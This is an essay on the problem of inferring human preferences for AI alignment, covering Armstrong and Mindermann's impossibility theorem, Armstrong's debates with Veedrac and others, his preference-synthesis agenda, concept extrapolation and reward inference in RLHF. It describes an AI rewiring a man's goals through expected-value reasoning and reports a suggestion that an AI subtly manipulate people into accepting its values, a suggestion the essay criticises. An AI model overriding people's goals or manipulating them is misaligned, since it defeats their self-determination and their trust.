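Armstrong suspected that the empathy machine made Veedrac doubt the theorem. Empathy makes other people seem to pursue good outcomes imperfectly, rather than pursue bad outcomes and systematically defeat themselves. But Veedrac had other reasons and explained them in two discussions.

Veedrac described a simple chess program that looks for the move with the highest score. A programmer could reverse the sign of every score and have the program look for the lowest one, which would make it what Armstrong calls "anti-rational". If this version ran on a computer that stores positive numbers the way other computers store negative ones, the same wires would carry the same signals as in the original. Veedrac concluded that the difference between rational and anti-rational exists only in the description, which was why Armstrong could not tell the two apart.

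Armstrong could accept all of that, but Veedrac thought it showed that reward functions were the wrong thing to look for and that real preferences were something else. In Veedrac's comparison with temperature scales, a machine told to maximise the number on the scale might heat the room or freeze it, depending on which way the scale runs, so anyone who wants warmth should aim at the heat itself. Veedrac argued that, in the same way, the goal should be to satisfy people's actual preferences and not to maximise a function that represents them.

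Veedrac also doubted that equally simple descriptions must correspond to equally simple physical systems. A program that moves downhill on a height map is about as simple as one that moves uphill on the same map inverted. But a physical system that goes down an actual mountain can be much simpler than one that climbs an inverted copy of it. If misery differs in quality from happiness, brains might have a similar asymmetry, and a brain that sought misery but systematically defeated itself might be more complicated than one that competently sought happiness.

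Veedrac's argument depends on feelings being real features of the world. Veedrac held that liking something is an emotional state that a person objectively has, and suggested that people avoid misery because it is bad, rather than the reverse. If so, a computer that understood what unhappiness is like would not need to assume what people prefer. It might fail because consciousness is hard to understand, but the answer would be possible to learn. Veedrac called an early version of the argument "pretty sketchy" and noted that it still needed to explain why no species evolved to maximise its own bad feelings.

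Armstrong replied that concerns like these were why someone has to solve the symbol grounding problem for humans, which means working out what the "symbols" in a person's brain refer to. An appendix to his paper with Mindermann gives an example. Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call. She might want to win the money, or she might want Bob to win because she hopes to seduce him. In one possible decision procedure, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half. In the other, she estimates it from how confidently Bob is playing and calls if it is below half. Both procedures lead her to call, but someone who could read the one she used would seem to know which outcome she wanted. That person would first have to be sure that the quantity labelled as her chance of winning represents her chance of winning.

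According to the appendix, evidence from inside the head could therefore help where behaviour does not. In the discussion, Armstrong maintained that simplicity alone could not settle the matter, and finally wrote, "Preferences don't exist in the territory, so I'm not following you, sorry!" The "territory" is the world itself, as opposed to someone's map of it. The exchange ends with Veedrac asking whether a superintelligent observer who fully understood consciousness would still deny that people have specific preferences.

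Armstrong and Veedrac used "preferences" to mean different things. Armstrong meant something an AI could safely maximise, which has to rank every outcome and specify which choices are mistakes, while Veedrac meant liking one thing more than another. Suppose a complete science of the brain showed that the man enjoys his chocolate, feels bad about it for an hour and is pleased whenever he eats salad. These facts would make it very hard to argue that he hates everything he eats. But an AI could not work out from them what to serve him when he is tired, because that depends on how much the enjoyment counts against the regret.

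Veedrac's objection is therefore strongest against the reversed reading, which is the hardest to rule out by appealing to simplicity. It is much less useful for choosing between the readings that the man's friends might argue about. Armstrong's denial that people objectively have "any specific set of preferences" is more convincing about a complete ranking of outcomes than about whether someone in agony wants it to stop.

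### Whether there is a fact to find

A lack of evidence does not show there is no fact. Historians may never find out what Julius Caesar ate on a particular morning, but he either ate bread or he didn't. The theorem shows that a policy and a preference for simplicity do not determine what someone wants. To conclude that nothing does, Armstrong also needs to show that facts about the brain don't determine it, or argue that those facts would still need interpreting.

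Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, defends the reality of beliefs by comparing them to centres of gravity. Nobody can find an object's centre of gravity by cutting it open, yet a claim about where it lies can be true or false. He illustrates real patterns with pictures of black and white bars that contain varying amounts of random noise. The bars are a real pattern, noticed or not, if describing them and listing the exceptions takes less information than listing every dot.

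Dennett had used a similar argument against the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined aliens able to predict people by physics alone. The Spanish article *Dennett y el realismo fisicista* explains his answer. The aliens could foresee every finger movement of a stockbroker placing an order, but they would miss a real pattern in the world unless they also saw that countless other movements would have placed the same order. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* makes a related point about an animal that looks for food in many different ways. "It wants food" explains all of this behavior, while no single chemical explanation does.

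This partly supports Veedrac. The woman pays for a class, buys running shoes and keeps promising her friends that she will come, and "she wants to exercise" describes the pattern in all of this. But the shortest description of her policy might use the same pattern without calling it a want. An observer could treat it as part of the planner, which produces her behaviour, and set her reward to 0. The pattern would be just as real, and the observer would still have to decide whether it was something to satisfy.

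Dennett accepts a similar limit in *Real Patterns*. He allows that two interpreters could attribute different beliefs to the same person, and that there might be no deeper fact about which beliefs the person really had. The interpreters would have found different but equally real patterns.

Dennett's method leaves fewer such ties than Armstrong's theorem does because it starts with more assumptions. According to *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), an object counts as an intentional system if people can usefully predict it by assuming that it will behave rationally. This rules out from the start any reading in which the man systematically defeats his own aims. Dennett also says to ask which desires a thing ought to have. A living creature ought to want food, which counts against the idea that the man hates every lunch. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this a normative assumption, an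 assumption about wants or mistakes that observation cannot supply. Asking what the man ought to want helps less with the choice he makes when he is tired, since a living creature ought to want both quick energy and good health.

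## What this means for AI systems that learn human values

*Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* applies the theorem to an ordinary engineering problem, in which a social media company wants to show its users less clickbait. The programmers collect examples of clickbait, record how people engage with them, and train a neural network to find other posts that attract the same kind of engagement. They label the clear hits and misses, retrain the network and repeat. Once the network works well, they audit a sample of its decisions and look inside it for features it shouldn't be using.

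Armstrong thinks this might well work. But he defines clickbait roughly as something a person is likely to click on but wouldn't ultimately want to see. The company's logs record what people click on but not what they ultimately want, so the programmers have to judge that themselves. They do so when they pick the first examples, label the candidates, decide how many rounds of training are enough, audit the results and choose which features to remove. Even fixing an "obvious" bug can add another such judgement. Programmers building a dog detector make similar choices, but they can aim at a fairly objective definition of a dog.

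The method works as long as programmers and users make the same judgments. A programmer might label a headline as clickbait if it promises to show what a forgotten actor looks like now. Most people who click on it would probably agree, but someone who has followed the actor for forty years might be delighted. Armstrong expects more trouble when the network has to classify kinds of post that nobody labelled. In his view, the human idea of a preference is a series of makeshift solutions produced by evolution, not one natural category, so the programmers' assumptions will extend badly to new cases and will need repeated patching.

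A system that recommends posts can also change what people want. An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* describes an AI that can either leave a man alone or rewire him to pursue a new goal expertly. Everything he does fits two readings: he always wanted the new goal in the event of being rewired, or he wanted only his old goal and the AI has overridden him.

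Even an AI that thinks the first reading is very unlikely may act on it. Suppose it gives that reading a probability of 1 per cent, and leaving the man alone is worth 0.5 to him on either reading. Rewiring him is worth 0.497 if the first reading is wrong and 1 if it is right, because the AI can then pick a goal that is easy to achieve. The expected value of rewiring him is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.497, or about 0.502, which is more than 0.5, so the AI rewires him. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism does not yet capture ideas such as mental integrity or self-determination, which people would use to object to the rewiring.

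### Looking inside the agent

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, and they hope that a few simple ones will suffice, given enough data. One candidate is the assumption that certain processes in a person's head reveal what the person wants. Their example of Alice, who calls at poker either to win money or to let Bob win, shows how this could work.

Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king. Her full house loses only if Bob holds the other two tens, which is one of the 990 pairs he could have. But Bob has been playing very confidently.

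If Alice goes by the cards, she puts her chance of winning at about 99.9 per cent and calls in order to win. If she goes by Bob's manner, she puts it at perhaps 20 per cent and calls in order to lose.

An observer who found the 20 per cent in Alice's head could still misread it. Perhaps she takes confident play as a sign of bluffing, and the number is really Bob's chance of winning. Then she calls because she expects him to lose and wants the money. The observer could check by recording the number over many hands and seeing whose wins it predicts. Armstrong proposes to work out what mental "symbols" mean in this way, by testing how well they predict things in the world. He warns that an observer who is free to define complicated internal variables can always find one that happens to fit.

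Steven Byrnes, commenting on Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020), asked whether a complete and perfect model of the human brain would help. Armstrong answered in a second post with the same main title, where he distinguished three kinds of access to an agent, Alice. With black-box access, an observer can find out what she does in any situation. With white-box access, the observer can also follow her algorithm step by step, but its parts are not labelled. Structured white-box access adds labels showing which part holds her beliefs, which holds her preferences and which selects her actions.

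Armstrong thinks simplicity is a good guide for getting from the black box to the white box, but not from the white box to the labels. Someone could swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" without changing the shape of the diagram, or redraw the boundaries so that the first two parts only pass information along and the action selector does all the processing. The redrawn version is nearly the same as the indifferent pair, and it is simpler than a sensible labelling because nobody has to specify where the real boundaries lie.

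People can rule out bad labellings by saying more about what the labels mean, for example that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, or that shouting and a red face indicate anger. Armstrong argues that people have to supply this information because observation reveals only the unlabelled algorithm. People also have to choose which labelled parts an AI should satisfy. Armstrong says that nothing in the universe compels anyone to accept his own proposal.

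A commenter argued that an AI might find the right boundaries by itself because they are useful. For example, hockey teams switch ends after the first period, so the second period is easier to explain for anyone who has separated each team's goal from its tactics. Armstrong replied that people find this separation easy because they already understand minds, but he agreed that an AI might find it easy too and that researchers should test this. The hockey example is a good reason to expect an AI to develop some notion of a goal. It is less help with deciding which of a tired team's plays are mistakes, which is the kind of question we face with the man's lunches.

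### Taking people at their word

Armstrong argues that even an AI that had read everything people write about what they want and regret would have to assume that they mean it in order to learn their preferences. It could instead treat every sentence as a "speech act", something people do for its effect, like a dishonest politician making a promise, and it would predict what people write next equally well.

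In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, programmers label a few examples, for instance marking a case of anchoring as a bias. The AI learns from these to tell sincere statements from lies and exaggerations, and can then learn the rest from novels, Wikipedia and psychology papers. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. He argues that anchoring is formally very close to a taste and quite unlike hindsight bias. An AI that has not grasped the distinction between preferences and biases would learn from a psychology paper only that a psychologist wrote it. Making the AI more intelligent would not help, because the categories are poorly defined.

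Sammy Martin suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. For example, people discount the future more in their actions than in their stated preferences, and that gap may reveal a bias. In 2026, roboticists tried something similar in a cooking task, combining explicit feedback with implicit signals. The combination improved the robot's estimates of people's preferences in simulation, and trials with real users showed a similar trend.

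A second source of evidence can make estimates more accurate. But the woman who approves of exercise and watches television has this kind of gap, and her friends disagree about whether her approval or her behavior is the bias. Martin accepted that designers would still need to say what counts as a bias, but hoped they would need to say less.

### Constructing a utility function

In his 2019 agenda, Armstrong chooses a set of assumptions and builds on them. The main one is that people's preferences are in the mental models they use to compare situations. In the Future of Life Institute podcast, he says that both choices and statements can mislead, but that a deliberate lie is a lie because the speaker's words differ from what they are modelling internally.

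The basic unit is a partial preference, which compares situations in one respect and ignores almost everything else. Armstrong's example is someone going to the cinema who would like a friend to come. This person's mental model contains the film, themselves and the friend, and the rest of the universe could be quite different without affecting it.

Most people have only a few such models in mind at any moment, so the AI has to draw out others with "one-step hypotheticals", which are short questions about imagined situations. They have to be short because a long question could create the preference it was meant to discover. The AI also estimates how strong each preference is and gives less weight to answers about extreme situations. It then groups similar preferences, extends them to new cases and combines them.

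The man who eats chocolate when he is tired can serve as a small case, with invented numbers. Asked about taste, he prefers chocolate to a sandwich with a weight of 4 and a sandwich to salad with a weight of 4, but chocolate to salad with a weight of only 2. These answers conflict, since the first two imply a gap of 8 between chocolate and salad. *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* handles such conflicts by choosing utilities that keep the squared errors small. If a is the gap between chocolate and the sandwich and b is the gap between the sandwich and salad, a simple version minimises

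(a − 4)² + (b − 4)² + (a + b − 2)²

The solution is a = b = 2. Suppose his answers about how he wants to feel in the afternoon score salad at 5, the sandwich at 4 and chocolate at 0. The AI adds the two sets of scores, and the sandwich gets the highest total.

The man also has a meta-preference, a preference about his preferences. He thinks his cravings when tired should not count, and this view has a weight of 4. If the AI subtracts 4 from the weight of each of his three taste preferences, none of them counts any longer, and salad ranks highest.

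| Lunch when tired | Taste | Afternoon | Total | Total after meta-preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Sandwich | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Chocolate | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The procedure produces an answer that the man's behaviour alone could not, but the answer depends on the designer's decisions to add the scores and to let a meta-preference cancel a taste. Armstrong accepts this, which is why he describes the utility function as something people construct rather than discover.

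The procedure can produce odd results, as Armstrong's own test case in *Full toy model for preference learning* shows. A robot sorts blue eggs and red cubes from a conveyor belt into bins. It has preferences about where on the belt an egg should be, but none between an egg on the belt and an egg anywhere else. The procedure fills this gap by giving both groups of positions the same average value. This makes some positions on the belt positively good for an egg, which Armstrong says is contrary to common sense. The robot's meta-preference that only the bins should matter happens to remove the problem. When purple cubes arrive, the robot could reasonably ignore them, treat them as partly red, or give them their own bin.

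### Objections to the synthesis

Extending preferences to new cases may be the hardest step. Armstrong suggested in his agenda that standard machine learning could already do it. One commenter, who valued the existence of positive conscious experiences, replied that extending this value to every physical system requires first knowing which systems have such experiences. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not solve this problem, but thought it belonged to the earlier step of working out what mental symbols mean. Moving the philosophical problem to that step still leaves it unsolved.

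Others doubted that the result should be a utility function. Armstrong wants one mainly for stability. He says in the podcast that agents without utility functions lose value pointlessly, and that people who gain more control over their own minds will therefore push themselves towards having one. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) dispute this, arguing that agents can avoid exploitation without a utility function and that people's preferences have real gaps. Someone choosing between a democracy where they risk severe poverty and a secure life without political freedom may not prefer either one or regard them as equal, but a utility function has to rank one above the other or score them equally.

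Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also deny that preferences are basic. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and from values such as health, beauty or honesty, and that an AI given only the resulting ranking will extend it badly to new options. They want the AI to model how a person evaluates options by each value, weighs the values against each other where possible, and then decides. Armstrong's procedure has some of this structure, since it keeps taste and health separate until the end. But it always adds them up, even when the person has no way to compare them.

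Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that "resource rationality", the idea that many apparent errors are sensible uses of limited time and mental effort, could provide the assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann found missing. It excludes the reading in which the man defeats his own aims, and it gives more weight to choices people make after longer thought, which probably favours salad. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a version in which biases were once efficient in some ancestral environment. They thought it would be extremely difficult to apply and objected that it equates human goals with evolution's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' version does not need to equate them, but they recommend it partly for its "normative appeal", so it too is an assumption about how people ought to be interpreted.

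Another commenter pointed out that once designers have chosen a procedure and a model of people, the AI has no "actual preferences" left to check its result against. Armstrong agreed. He relies instead on strong general preferences, such as not killing everyone, to keep the synthesis from ending in disaster, and on people judging the finished function by broader standards. But people tend to reject values that others impose on them, and may well answer "no!" when a machine tells them what they really want. Armstrong suggests involving them in the construction. He also writes that if the function seems safe enough, designers might want the AI to subtly manipulate people into accepting it. A commenter objected that anyone who found out would trust the AI even less. The objection seems right, especially since the agenda uses only short questions to avoid manipulating people.

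Charlie Steiner liked the agenda but thought it specified too many parts by hand. Researchers in image recognition designed features by hand for years, and then much larger models with far fewer hand-made parts did better. Steiner also distrusted the use of meta-preferences, because people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if an AI followed them.

However, Steiner did not think a large model trained only to predict people would be enough. Such a model might describe a person in terms of organs and cells, while the person cares about being "healthy". The two descriptions lead to much the same choices today, but someone who wants to be healthy might one day accept becoming a cyborg, while someone who wants to preserve their organs would not. A commenter proposed that the AI look for cases where its interpretations conflict and ask people about them. Steiner doubted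 that people's answers about such unfamiliar situations would be reliable.

### Concept extrapolation

Armstrong's later work concentrates on this problem of new situations. By 2022 he had left Oxford for the company Aligned AI, and in the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* he described extending concepts safely as the centre of the alignment problem. He uses the term "model splintering" for cases where the features behind a goal stop occurring together.

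In one of Armstrong's examples, an AI learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". Then it learns to change the words. It has to decide whether its reward depended on the faces or the text, because the two always matched in its training data. Armstrong's team built a benchmark in which the AI should detect that the two features no longer match and produce several candidate rewards. He says that counting two features here, and not hundreds, is a human judgement, though unlabelled data can show which features actually occur separately.

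Armstrong still denies that there is a "true essence of human value" to find, and concludes that no theory guarantees either success or failure. He takes encouragement from the claim that all men are created equal, which eventually led to votes for women. Its writers did not intend this, but he regards it as a successful extension of a value. When several extensions remain possible, he suggests combining them cautiously, so that no plausible value loses too much. Combining them helps little when two values are exact opposites. He would ignore a reversal unless there were some evidence for it, which is sensible but is another normative assumption.

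### Learning from human text and feedback

Developers of language models mostly rely on human text and feedback to supply such assumptions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that models trained on text may learn roughly what people mean by words such as "helpful", but that these models represent people poorly on their own. The tests of GPT-4o described earlier are consistent with this view. The model inferred people's tastes in sweets much as other people do, but predicted that they would gamble far more rationally than they did.

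In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs and an algorithm infers a reward from their choices. The usual assumption is noisy rationality, under which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(βU), where U is the option's value to the person and β is how reliably the person picks the better option. With β set to 1, an answer that people choose 73 per cent of the time is assigned a value 1 higher than the alternative. The inferred difference is the same whether people chose the answer because it was accurate or because it flattered them.

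Research published in 2026 still starts from a model of this kind, because the algorithm cannot observe a person's reward directly. Most methods assume that people comparing clips of a robot's behaviour add up the rewards within each clip, but someone might instead prefer a clip because it ends with the robot close to its goal. Experiments suggest that the learned reward is more accurate when the model matches how people make comparisons. Designers can improve the match by testing which model best predicts people's choices, but they cannot learn from that test whether someone who picks the flattering answer wants flattery or has a weakness for it.
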